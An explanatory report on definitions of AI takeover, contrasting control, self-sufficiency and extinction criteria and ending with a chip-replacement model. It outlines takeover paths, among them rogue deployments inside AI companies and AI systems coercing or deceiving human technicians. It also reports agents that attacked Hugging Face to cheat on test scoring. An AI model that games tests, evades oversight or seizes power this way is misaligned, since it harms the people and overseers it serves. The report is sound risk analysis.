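# Defining AI Takeover: Self-Sufficiency, Human Extinction and What Each Definition Counts

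## What is an AI takeover, and what are the two ways of defining it?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems, rather than humans, come to hold decisive power over the world without humans having validly granted it. Researchers who study catastrophic risk consider it one of the worst possible outcomes of advanced AI, and it now appears in official reports and AI companies' safety policies as well as in science fiction. Some people use the term for a world in which AI systems rule over surviving humans, while others use it for human extinction. Definitions also differ on details such as what would count as a valid grant of power.

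In rough outline, the fear is that companies build AI systems that can plan and act on their own, and people hand these systems more and more of the work that keeps a society running, such as writing software, moving money, managing power grids and advising generals. Some of the systems turn out to pursue aims that nobody meant them to have, and when people notice and try to switch them off or retrain them, the systems are capable enough to prevent it. From then on, the systems' aims determine what happens, whatever people want.

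The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, lists three factors that would all have to be present for this to happen. AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, for example by hiding their behaviour from the people who monitor them, carrying out long plans and evading attempts to stop them. They would also need a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully. Finally, humans would have to deploy them somewhere that gave them the opportunity, such as a financial system or a cloud computing platform. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible.

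Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI could be dangerous without being conscious or hostile. More resources, continued operation and freedom from interference can help a system finish almost any large task. They add that whether a given system acts on these considerations depends on how people built it and on the constraints around it, so a capable AI will not necessarily seek power.

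### The basic terms

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a harmless example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that location rather than to collect the coin, but the two behaviours looked the same in training. Misalignment can also come from human feedback. In another experiment in the report, human evaluators rated a system's answers, and the system became better at convincing them its answers were correct without giving correct answers more often. These failures did little damage because the systems had limited capabilities. People who worry about takeover fear a similar mismatch in a much more capable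 system, and the report leaves open whether the misbehaviour of existing systems foreshadows this.

Official documents mostly avoid the word "takeover" and speak of *loss of control*, meaning that AI systems operate without anyone being able to direct or stop them. Loss of control overlaps with takeover but is not the same thing. For example, a program might copy itself onto thousands of rented servers around the world, where nobody can find and delete every copy. People would have lost control of that program, but it would not govern anything, and most of them might never notice that it exists.

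*Disempowerment* means that humans lose power over their own lives or over the direction of society. A small case would be a parliament that still votes but always approves what an AI system drafts, because no member can follow the budget any longer. Disempowerment can happen without violence or even much discomfort. In the extreme form that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, people remain numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. This can happen through piecemeal delegation, where each decision to hand a job to a machine is reasonable on its own, but together the decisions weaken the institutions through which people could have changed course. Delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people delegate all the time and keep the means to take the job back. Definitions of AI takeover differ on whether to include such a gradual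 loss of power.

*Extinction* means that no humans are left alive anywhere. A pandemic that killed everyone except a few island communities would not count. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the last survivors, which is much harder than showing that a disaster would be enormous.

The widest of these terms is *existential catastrophe*, which means extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future. A permanent tyranny would qualify, and so would a collapse that left a few million people alive but never able to rebuild. The philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped outcomes this way in 2002, as did Toby Ord in 2020. The loss must be permanent, so a dark age of three centuries followed by recovery would not count, however many people suffered in it. A takeover is a separate idea because it concerns who holds power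 rather than what becomes of humanity's long-run prospects.

### Control, self-sufficiency and extinction

The *control criterion*, which underlies most talk of takeover, defines it by who decides the course of civilisation, whether or not people survive. This is closest to the ordinary meaning of "takeover", but it is hard to apply. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom establish what control is. They propose that being in control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that account, control comes in degrees and at different levels, and one group can have it while another does not. A town may run its schools as it likes but have no say over whether its country goes to war. Judging whether AI systems have taken over therefore requires first settling which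 decisions matter, whose loss of control over them counts, and how complete that loss has to be.

The two criteria with which this report is chiefly concerned each put something more definite in place of that question.

The *self-sufficiency criterion* is met when a self-sufficient AI population exists, meaning AI systems, together with the machines, power and industry they need, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. The deaths are hypothetical, a way to test whether the population still depends on human work.

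The *extinction criterion* is the test of whether AI has caused the death of all humans.

Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea of a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone in January 2026, in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She is a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. She wanted to forecast something more concrete than "artificial general intelligence", a term for AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work, because people had begun to argue over whether such AI had already arrived. Her professional interest is in whether AI systems could take over the world, so she considered forecasting that more directly, for instance by asking when AI systems could take over if they worked together. She decided against it, partly because "what counts as 'takeover' is confusing".

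Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a fairly well-defined milestone to watch for, not as the meaning of "takeover". It is closely connected to one especially frightening kind of takeover, in which misaligned AI systems kill everyone, because AI systems that wiped out humanity while they still needed human labour would also bring about their own end. She also says that not every takeover involves extinction.

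The claims differ in kind. For example, whether a country can grow all its own food is a condition that can hold or fail under any government. A coup changes who rules, and can happen in a country that imports all its food. A famine is an outcome, and knowing that one occurred doesn't tell us who was in charge or how they came to power. Similarly, self-sufficiency is a condition of the world, extinction is an outcome, and the control criterion concerns how power is distributed between humans and AI systems, which is what a takeover changes.

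A self-sufficient AI population could exist without a takeover. Suppose companies automate every mine, chip factory and power station involved in making AI, and the machines keep doing what people tell them. The machines could carry on if all humans died, but nobody has lost any power to them. This meets the self-sufficiency criterion but not the other two.

The opposite case is more troubling. Suppose that AI systems run every government and every army. People are alive and fed, and most live much as they did before, but they cannot change the systems' decisions by voting or protesting. Human technicians still repair the power stations, since no robot can yet do the job well enough. The AI systems are not self-sufficient, because without the technicians the power stations would break down and the computers would stop. AI has not caused human extinction either. But AI systems, rather than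 humans, decide the course of civilisation. This world meets only one of the three tests, yet most people would say without hesitation that AI had taken over.

The technicians in this story could threaten to stop work. If they could act together and force the AI systems to give way, humans would still hold some power, and it would be less clear whether the control criterion was met. The example assumes that the systems can prevent this by paying the technicians well, threatening them, or hiding from them how much depends on their work. Human rulers have kept control before while depending on workers for skills they lacked themselves, such as repairing aqueducts. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

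Cotra discussed her proposal with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who expects self-sufficiency to take far longer than she does, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (*Asterisk*, 2026). Lee agreed that a stranger version of the same arrangement might one day be possible, in which an AI model makes all of a society's high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the manual work as instructed. He thought this could become possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he doubted that people would put up with it and hoped they would not.

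### What turns on the choice

The choice of definition determines which futures count as takeovers to prevent. Someone who equates takeover with extinction would not include the world of the technicians, and might even consider it a good outcome, although the people in it have lost something very large. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says that even when humanity survives a takeover, humans end up disempowered and the future is likely to be much less good.

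It also decides what number a person reports when somebody asks how likely a takeover is. The notes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, define takeover by power, as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all of it, and then guess that literal human extinction would follow in about 25% of such cases. The author calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figure is best taken as an illustration. Suppose that a forecaster accepts it and puts the chance of a takeover, in the sense of seized power, at 20%. The chance of a takeover that ends in extinction is then

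$$0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.05,$$

or 5%. Asked for "the risk of AI takeover", this forecaster could honestly answer 20% or 5% without changing a single belief about the world. A second forecaster who thinks that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone would give nearly the same answer either way, and so might not see that there was anything to clarify. The probability of self-sufficiency is a different number again. A person can be confident that machines will some day be able to run without us and still think a takeover unlikely, because the machines may remain obedient.

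Last, the definition affects when people would be warned. Extinction cannot serve as a warning, since nobody would be left to act on it. People could in principle check for self-sufficiency in advance by finding out which parts of the work that keeps AI systems running still need a human. But the answer may be unclear for some time, while robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the last few people are. The warning may also come too late. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and expects weaker milestones to matter more for policy, such as the number of humans that a given population of AI systems still needs. She warns against putting off safety measures until a self-sufficient AI population obviously exists.

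In the scenario with the technicians, AI would already have taken power without being self-sufficient, so a warning system that watched only for self-sufficiency would not have gone off yet. Watching for the change in power itself would in principle give an earlier warning. But somebody would have to recognise the change while it could still be undone, and they might not notice it if ministers still signed the laws and generals kept their posts.

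## Why do people mean different things by "takeover"?

To notice a takeover while people can still undo it, they have to know what counts as one, and researchers define it differently. Their definitions are all versions of the control criterion, but they differ on how much control AI systems must gain and how they gain it. None requires that all humans die or that AI systems be able to keep going without people.

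The definitions differ largely because the writers had different purposes. One was sorting out his own probabilities, another was estimating deaths, a third wanted to persuade sceptical readers that AI could beat humanity at all, and a fourth was building an argument in numbered steps. Each definition suits its purpose. Problems mostly arise when readers apply one writer's number or conclusion to another writer's definition.

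### Four definitions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote his definition in 2023 because people kept asking him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and he thought the question had many versions with different answers. By "AI takeover" he means an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people failed to build systems that share human values or care a lot about helping humans. Humans need not die, and he allows that such a future may not be objectively terrible. He calls it a takeover because humanity has given up control over its destiny. The definition covers both governing systems that humans built and those that came later from AI that had not itself taken over. He distinguishes takeover from other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments people make during very fast change.

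Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research define takeover more strictly. Misaligned AI systems must seize effectively all the power of civilisations that originated on Earth. The definition excludes cases where the systems got their power by paying humans or trading with them and largely kept their side of the deals. It also excludes cases where some group of humans controls the systems, or where an appreciable share of the power belongs to digital post-humans, such as computer emulations of human minds. The strictness suits his question, which is what happens to people once AI systems can do whatever they like with them. If humans still had an army or something to bargain with, he would also have to consider the bargaining.

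Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 about whether AI could "defeat" humanity. He used the word to mean killing or enslaving all of us, or containing us by force, and explicitly excluded subtle manipulation and people becoming less well informed. He argued only about what AI systems could do if they had that goal, and left why they would have it for later essays.

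To show that this didn't depend on vastly superhuman intelligence, Karnofsky imagined a system that could do roughly the work of a person at a computer. Using cost estimates by Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that the computing power needed to create the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equivalent to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He was describing a contest of force, so his test is whether AI systems could physically overpower everyone. If people could still move about freely but elections changed nothing, that would not clearly be a defeat in his sense, though Christiano could well call it a takeover.

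The fourth definition sits inside a longer argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are very capable, make plans, and understand what having power would do for them.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
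4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, with a large impact (he suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage in total).
5. This grows until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The fifth step of Carlsmith's argument is what other people call a takeover. He is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on us after we have lost control of them, and he says he is not assuming that humans should always keep power. The sixth step, that this disempowerment would be a catastrophe, is a separate claim, so a reader can accept the first five steps and reject it. Christiano's definition includes part of that judgement, since a world run by AI systems that care a lot about helping us would not qualify as a takeover.

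### What people would lose

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales uses "takeover" to mean AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. He sets aside cases where groups of humans use AI to seize power for themselves, and cases where AI has merely made the world too complicated for people to steer. He argues that researchers have put much more effort into showing that AI systems might gain vast power than into examining whether humans would then lose theirs.

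Bales argues that one side can gain power without the other losing it, and that assuming otherwise confuses two meanings of "power". *Power over* somebody is, roughly, the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the other has thereby lost power. *Power to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things, and a person can gain it without anyone else losing power. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and influential, and the patients can also do more than before.

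The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and similar resources help with almost any goal. This is a claim about "power to", meaning the ability to achieve goals. It does not imply that people will end up with less power, so anyone who predicts that has to explain how it would happen.

Bales then separates three things that could happen to people.

*Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over humans. The definition specifies "illegitimate" because some power over others is harmless. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them, since they have agreed to this and benefit from it. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, though he thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people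 under it. Some cases are hard to classify, such as an AI system that pays good wages to direct human labour purely for its own ends. This may not count as domination if the test is whether the workers benefit, but it does if the test is whether the system acts *for* their benefit.

*Incapacitation* means that people lose the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends, and activities they find meaningful. AI systems could cause this without giving anyone orders, for example by taking the land and energy that people need.

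*Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales defines this at the level of the species. A human dictator who decided everything would be awful for everyone else, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be making those decisions.

He also distinguishes between having power and exercising it. On one well-known view in political philosophy, a master dominates a slave even if the master is kind and never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time. Bales thinks it fairly clear that AI systems would dominate people in this sense if they became capable and numerous enough and ran crucial military and economic systems, so he concentrates on whether they would exercise that power.

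Whether an AI system would seek control over humanity depends a lot on the scope of its goals. A trading system that aims only to advise on one trade within the next minute has little use for such control. One that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might treat even slight human interference as a threat and try to prevent it. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop goals that broad.

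Whether AI systems would gain from controlling people also depends on how useful and how dangerous people are to them. Weak systems can't control people, and very strong ones may have little to gain from it, because they can do the work themselves and people can't hurt them. Power over people is most attractive between these extremes, in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", though he says that such a zone might not exist. Even inside it, AI systems might do better by trading with people than by forcing them, since force is risky and people would fight back, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

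Progress towards self-sufficiency could make AI domination less likely but human extinction more likely. AI systems that no longer gained anything from human labour would have one less motive for ruling people, but also one less reason not to harm them.

Bales finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI systems that are far more capable than humans, have enormously ambitious goals and pursue power without limit. He thinks the case for such disempowerment is relatively strong if those assumptions hold and notably weaker if they don't, and he considers the existing arguments for them speculative. This is only partly reassuring, because AI systems could dominate people just by holding power over them, even without using it, and that kind of domination doesn't depend on how ambitious the systems' goals are. Many more futures count as takeovers under a definition that includes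 such power than under one that requires AI systems to strip people of their livelihoods.

### What a definition has to settle

These accounts leave open six questions about how to define takeover. How much power must AI systems have, and over what territory? Does it matter whether they took the power or were given it, whether they use it, and whether humans could get it back? Do the systems' values matter? For each question, two cases that differ in one detail show how the answer changes what counts as takeover.

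Definitions of takeover differ in how much power AI systems must hold. Carlsmith has since suggested, in an online exchange, that a takeover is any scenario in which AI systems not directly descended from human minds end up with *most* of the power or resources. Greenblatt's standard is effectively all power. If AI systems controlled nine-tenths of the world's wealth and most of its weapons, but an alliance of states kept enough missiles under human command to deter any attack, AI would have taken over by Carlsmith's standard but not by Greenblatt's. Without those missiles, AI would have taken over by both standards.

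The amount of power also matters to anyone arguing that a takeover is likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an argument can show that AI systems would pursue some power without showing that they would pursue a catastrophic amount. Most people want a salary, but far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. If a definition of takeover requires less power, it is easier to argue that a takeover is likely, but that conclusion is also less alarming.

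Definitions can disagree about how much territory AI systems must take. Bales describes a case in which humanity keeps control of most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. They leave Earth alone because they care slightly about humans, or because human weapons make an attack too risky. If they took Earth as well, it would be a takeover on anyone's definition. In Bales's case, people may run a flourishing society, but they have no say in nearly everything the AI civilisation does. Greenblatt's wording seems to count this as a takeover, since AI systems hold almost all the power that ever came from Earth. Karnofsky's counts it only if the AI systems also stop people from leaving Earth, because they would then have contained humanity. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment, because he finds it hard to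 separate that question from how bad the situation would be.

The same problem comes up on a smaller scale. Karnofsky describes AI systems holding a defended site that governments hesitate to attack, much as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. He sees this as a stage on the way to defeating humanity, but it would not yet count as a takeover under any of the four definitions.

People disagree more sharply about whether it matters if AI systems took power or were given it. AI systems might seize every army and central bank in one night, or voters in every country might, after an honest campaign, adopt constitutions that hand over the same institutions. Matthew Barnett, a frequent critic of arguments for AI risk, cares a great deal about this difference. Commenting on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he described violent takeover as acquiring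 power "unlawfully or destructively" in order to control everything. He has also asked Carlsmith about a peaceful case in which AI systems gain legal rights and lawfully accumulate most of the world's wealth and political power while humans thrive. Carlsmith answered that if AI systems not descended from human minds held most of the power, he would want to call this a takeover and say that humans had lost power. He would call it a *bad* takeover only if the systems had gravely broken the norms by which people cooperate, for instance through violence, or if the resulting future was very low in value.

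Greenblatt's exclusion of honest trade points the other way, but it is awkward to apply when AI systems buy power with promises. Whether the purchase counts as a takeover then depends on whether they largely keep those promises, which may not be clear on the day of the sale.

Some people would say AI systems have taken over once they are able to overrule every government, even if they never do it. Others would say so only once the systems use that power. The ability is harder to observe, because a government that is never overruled behaves much the same whether or not AI systems could overrule it. But by the time the systems use their power, they already have what they need to win.

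Definitions also differ on whether a takeover must be permanent. Suppose that AI systems govern the world for ten years, until engineers find a way to shut them down and people hold elections again. Carlsmith's fifth step requires permanent disempowerment, so it would happen only if the engineers never succeeded, and during those ten years nobody could tell whether they would. Ordinary usage is looser, since historians still call it a coup when a general seizes power and loses it ten years later. Requiring permanence makes sense if the aim is to identify existential catastrophes, which have to be permanent, but it makes a takeover almost impossible to confirm while it is going on.

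Finally, two equally complete seizures of power could differ in the AI systems' values. The systems might have strange aims that have nothing to do with us, or they might care a great deal about helping people and think we were governing badly. Only the first case meets Christiano's definition. Greenblatt's could include both, because he uses "misaligned" to mean that the systems egregiously go against their developer's intentions, and a developer who wanted an obedient assistant did not intend for it to seize power, even benevolently. An advantage of leaving values out of the definition, as Carlsmith's fifth step does, is that people can agree on whether a takeover happened while still disagreeing about whether it was bad.

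### Barnett's objection to "disempowerment"

Several of these definitions rely on the word "disempowerment", which Barnett thinks is too broad. In 2024 he commented on Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), which concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He said that the word could describe two very different situations. In one, humans receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living, and AI systems generally treat them well. In the other, AI systems keep humans permanently poor and oppressed. Barnett considers the first acceptable and more or less the default outcome, and the second much worse and less likely. He argued that a writer who doesn't separate them can show that some outcome in this wide range will happen and then imply that it is bad.

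Dung replied that he could have explained the notion more clearly but mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction. He thought the ambiguity affected only one premise of his argument, that powerful misaligned AI would try to disempower humanity. Someone who expects AI systems to compromise with people should find the comfortable version much more likely than the oppressive one.

Barnett is right about the word "takeover". *Levels of Doom*, an online essay, describes the same confusion over "disempowerment", which some people take to imply extinction and others take to describe a world that is good to live in. The essay adds that many people already feel both disempowered and fine.

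But his comfortable case is ambiguous, because it describes people's income and treatment but not who makes the decisions. A company's founder may own 1% of its shares and still control it if those shares carry special voting rights, while another shareholder may collect most of the dividends and have no vote. Similarly, humans with 1% of the world's income might still elect governments whose laws bind the AI systems, and could vote themselves a larger share. Or the AI systems might have chosen the 1% figure and be able to cut it to zero at any time. People live equally well in both versions, and neither involves incapacitation in Bales's terms, but in the second AI systems have disenfranchised humanity and plausibly dominate it.

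So Barnett's distinction between good and bad treatment doesn't replace the distinction between having control and lacking it. A definition of takeover needs the distinction about control, and an assessment of how bad a takeover would be needs both. Barnett's objection does expose a problem in Dung's paper, which defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future. Dung compares this to the position of chimpanzees, whose living conditions depend on human goals. That is also true of chimpanzees in an excellent sanctuary, so the definition includes cases where humans live comfortably but lack control. Dung's reply says he did not mainly have such cases in mind.

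Barnett has since drawn a different distinction, between AI systems taking power by force and humans willingly transferring it through legal and economic processes. He thinks the second would probably be good, or at least morally neutral. A reader asked him about AI systems that lawfully buy up farmland for other uses until large numbers of people can no longer provide for themselves. Barnett agreed that it would be bad if AI systems or humans left a large fraction of humanity destitute and dying, but he thought this very unlikely in an economy as rich as the one he expects. His answer implies that a lawful transfer of power could still have an unacceptable outcome. A definition of takeover can be based on how AI systems gained power or on how people fare afterwards, but it should make clear which one it uses.

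### The dispute over the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together, without authorisation, to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most did so to learn how an automated system would score their tests, so that they could cheat more effectively.

Cotra, one of the independent investigators, later wrote in her newsletter that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted the remark in *Import AI 471*, along with her qualification that a takeover would start with the AI company itself. Clark was also alarmed. He was struck that the agents cooperated and even sacrificed their own results for the group, which he thinks humans have historically been very bad at doing.

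Cotra predicted that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be capable of setting up a *rogue deployment* inside an AI company, meaning AI systems that run without the knowledge or control of the people responsible. Some readers could not see how agents that cheat on a test were halfway to taking over the world. One asked what the mechanism would be and doubted that most candidates, from superhuman persuasion to a sudden coup by robots, would be available within six months, though Cotra had not predicted a takeover that soon.

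She added that a lasting rogue deployment could draw in newer and more capable models as the company developed them. As the company handed more of its work to AI agents, the rogue group could come to control the company's operations and the development of future systems. By then, governments and armies might depend completely on those systems, which would make it possible to seize what she called hard power. This path doesn't require AI systems that could operate without people, because the company's staff and suppliers could keep providing the computers and electricity throughout.

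Much of the disagreement concerned what the 50% measured. Cotra meant it as a comparison with the cheating that researchers had publicly documented six months earlier, not as a probability. A typical case then involved a single agent that tampered with its own test or looked up the answers. She said that since then more agents took part, they cooperated, their unintended goals were more ambitious and lasted longer, and they were more deceptive. These are mostly changes in what AI systems are inclined to do. The reader who asked about mechanisms wanted to know what the systems would be *able* to do, and what access to weapons or institutions they would have. A takeover needs inclination, ability and opportunity, so agents could be more than halfway there in inclination but still far away in ability and opportunity.

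The agents in the incident gained only a very small fraction of the power that a takeover would require on any of the four definitions. They governed nobody, and outside investigators could study their messages and publish the findings. Even complete control of one AI company would not count as a takeover for Christiano or Greenblatt as long as governments could still close the company down. It might count for someone who dates a takeover from the moment people can no longer prevent it, because on Cotra's path that moment could come before any government could see that it had lost anything.

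Another reader proposed a simpler explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and that sending messages and hiding information helped them do it. This fits what the investigators found about the agents' aims, and Cotra says the agents were not trying very hard to be stealthy or to plan for the long term. It explains less well why some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others. Cotra's estimate depends on agents going from cheating during a test to pursuing an aim that lasts beyond it, such as keeping a rogue deployment running. She thinks one more jump of the same size could take them there. The incident shows that the last jump was large, but a single comparison over six months is weak evidence for the size of the next one.

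## What would make a population of AI systems self-sufficient?

On Cotra's path to takeover, a rogue deployment depends on a company's staff and suppliers for computers and electricity. If all those people died, the power grid would eventually fail and the deployment would stop running. The self-sufficiency criterion concerns what AI systems would need in order to keep running without them.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers a population of AI systems self-sufficient if the AI systems "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human suddenly dropped dead. She includes in that population the physical infrastructure it needs, which consists of the chips the AI systems run on, the industry that produces and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry.

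Cotra uses "indefinitely" to mean until the population reaches hard physical limits. She expects that to involve colonising space, but anyone who thinks this impossible can picture growth up to the largest AI population Earth could support. She also expects such a population to train much more capable successors quickly, but leaves this out of the definition because she wants a minimal threshold.

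The copying in her definition is more demanding than what AI safety researchers call autonomous replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses that term for AI systems that copy themselves, spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles without human help. A program that had copied itself onto thousands of rented servers could do all this, but it would still stop running once nobody maintained the servers.

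### What the population would have to do

A self-sufficient population of AI systems would first have to avoid powering down, which Cotra compares to the way our bodies constantly repair themselves. With hardware like today's, the AI systems would have to operate swarms of robots that maintain the power stations, the grid and the buildings that house the chips. Without human technicians, the robots would also have to fix the cooling when a pump seizes.

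Even a population of AI systems that never grew would need a working chip industry to be self-sufficient. Chips, pumps and robots eventually wear out beyond repair, and a stockpile of spare parts only delays the need to manufacture replacements. Making a replacement chip requires the same mines, factories and machinery as making an additional one.

The AI systems could first make more copies of themselves by training smaller models to imitate the larger ones, or by making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Cotra thinks these gains would eventually run out. To keep growing, the AI systems would then have to operate robots that extract high-purity quartz from specialised mines, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns using light. The robots would also have to construct large buildings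 for the chips and new power sources to run them.

A population of AI systems that grew by many orders of magnitude would also need to find new materials and energy as the old ones ran short. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, and finds that cheap oil would run out once the economy was several times the size of today's. Coal and natural gas could power growth for far longer, until their effects on the climate set a limit. Solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace them, which would slow growth but not stop it. Binder is less worried about most minerals, because mining makes up only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without holding back the rest of the economy.

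Cotra adds that the population might have to cope with heating and pollution from its own industry, and protect itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. To do this, it would need new science, eventually far beyond what humans know. She speculates that the AI systems might eventually run inside microscopic machines, a bit like bacteria, that build copies of themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

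Engineers worked on a similar problem long before modern AI. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), a chapter of a NASA study, proposed an automated factory on the Moon that could build duplicates of itself, though people would control it remotely. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, sets out three requirements for such a system. It must be able to handle matter in every way needed to build itself (matter closure), generate enough energy in the right forms (energy closure), and control every process involved (information closure).

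The book treats the factory system of the United States as proof that complete matter and energy closure is possible. It counts an economy that makes all of its own structure as self-replicating even if humans operate the machines, so human industry already qualifies. Cotra's test is stricter because it removes the human operators, so the machines must supply all the control and do the manual work that people now do around them.

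### Why deployment counts as well as ability

AI systems might be able to do every job in the AI production stack, meaning everything it takes to make and run them, without actually doing those jobs. In Cotra's example, AI could build and maintain power stations by operating robots, but humans still do this work, so few of the necessary robots exist. If the humans died, the AI systems might struggle to build and deploy robots before the grid failed, though Cotra allows that they might find a creative solution. On her definition, this population is probably not self-sufficient, however capable its software is.

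Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set a different threshold in an earlier post on X. According to Coinlive and ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, he defined artificial general intelligence as AI powerful enough that, if all humans suddenly disappeared and it had been uploaded into robot bodies, it could carry on civilisation on its own. He called this very hard to measure, but thought it captured the difference many people sense between general intelligence and the AI they are used to.

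Buterin's thought experiment supplies the robot bodies, while Cotra's requires that suitable robots already exist or that the AI systems could build them in time. The AI in the power station example could therefore meet Buterin's definition years before it belonged to a population that met Cotra's. Buterin's definition also requires that civilisation would continue, which a fixed number of AI systems might manage, while Cotra's requires a growing population.

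Cotra considers the milestone's dependence on deployment an advantage because it brings out a real disagreement about how soon the AI industry will automate itself. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers to race to do so as soon as they can, because automation would be faster and cheaper. She guesses that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay this within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years, though she calls the matter an open research problem. If some suppliers were slow, AI companies could try to do that work themselves.

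The weak point is that the stack extends far beyond the AI industry. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, asked about the thousands of components further up the supply chain, whose makers may have less incentive to automate. A mine that sells little of its output to chip makers, for example, has no special reason to automate quickly. Cotra answered that she expects companies to develop general-purpose robots that can learn a very broad range of physical tasks, so nobody would have to automate each small supplier separately. If those robots arrive late or cost too much, deployment could trail ability by much more than two years.

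A population of AI systems would be self-sufficient if it could continue after humans died, even if humans had built every robot and power station, willingly or because AI systems had tricked or coerced them.

### An illustrative model of replacement

A very simple model makes the requirement to replace worn-out parts more precise. The numbers are illustrative. Let $N$ be the number of working chips and $f$ the share that fails each year. Let $p$ be the number of new chips that machines make each year, per existing chip, with no human labour. Treating both as continuous rates,

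$$\frac{dN}{dt} = (p-f)N, \qquad N(t) = N_0 e^{(p-f)t}.$$

The stock grows if $p$ is above $f$ and shrinks if it is below. Take $f = 10\%$ and $p = 0$, meaning that no chip factory can run without people. After the humans die, half the chips are gone in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.10} \approx 6.9 \text{ years},$$

and nine-tenths are gone in 23. If machines could keep $p$ at 5%, the first half would last about 14 years, but the population would still die out. At exactly 10% it would hold steady, which falls short of Cotra's definition because it would not be growing.

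A failure rate of 10% is close to one estimate based on real hardware. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, chip failures caused 148 interruptions in 54 days, and failures in the chips' memory caused another 72. At that rate, TrendForce reports, about 9% of the chips would fail each year. But not every interruption means a dead chip, since some chips work again after a reset or repair. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large AI computing system, found that some errors did not stop the job that was running. It also projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with failures.

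The true failure rate could be much lower. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95% of the chips survived for three years. After six years, more than 90% were still working in that section's best positions and more than 60% in its worst. Those six-year figures imply failure rates of at most about 2% a year in the best positions and 9% in the worst. At 2%, half the stock would take about 35 years to fail instead of seven.

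He adds that companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. A population with no new chips would have no reason to do that, so the relevant lifespan for the model is the physical one. But all these figures come from places where people maintained the cooling and power supply. Without those people, $f$ would probably rise unless robots did the job equally well.

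The model also measures the population in chips, while Cotra measures it in copies. Suppose nobody makes any new chips, but better software raises the number of copies per chip at a rate of 30% a year for five years and then stops improving. The number of copies would grow to about 2.7 times its starting level, then fall back to that level over the next ten years. The population would seem to thrive without us for the first five years, even though it was never self-sufficient.

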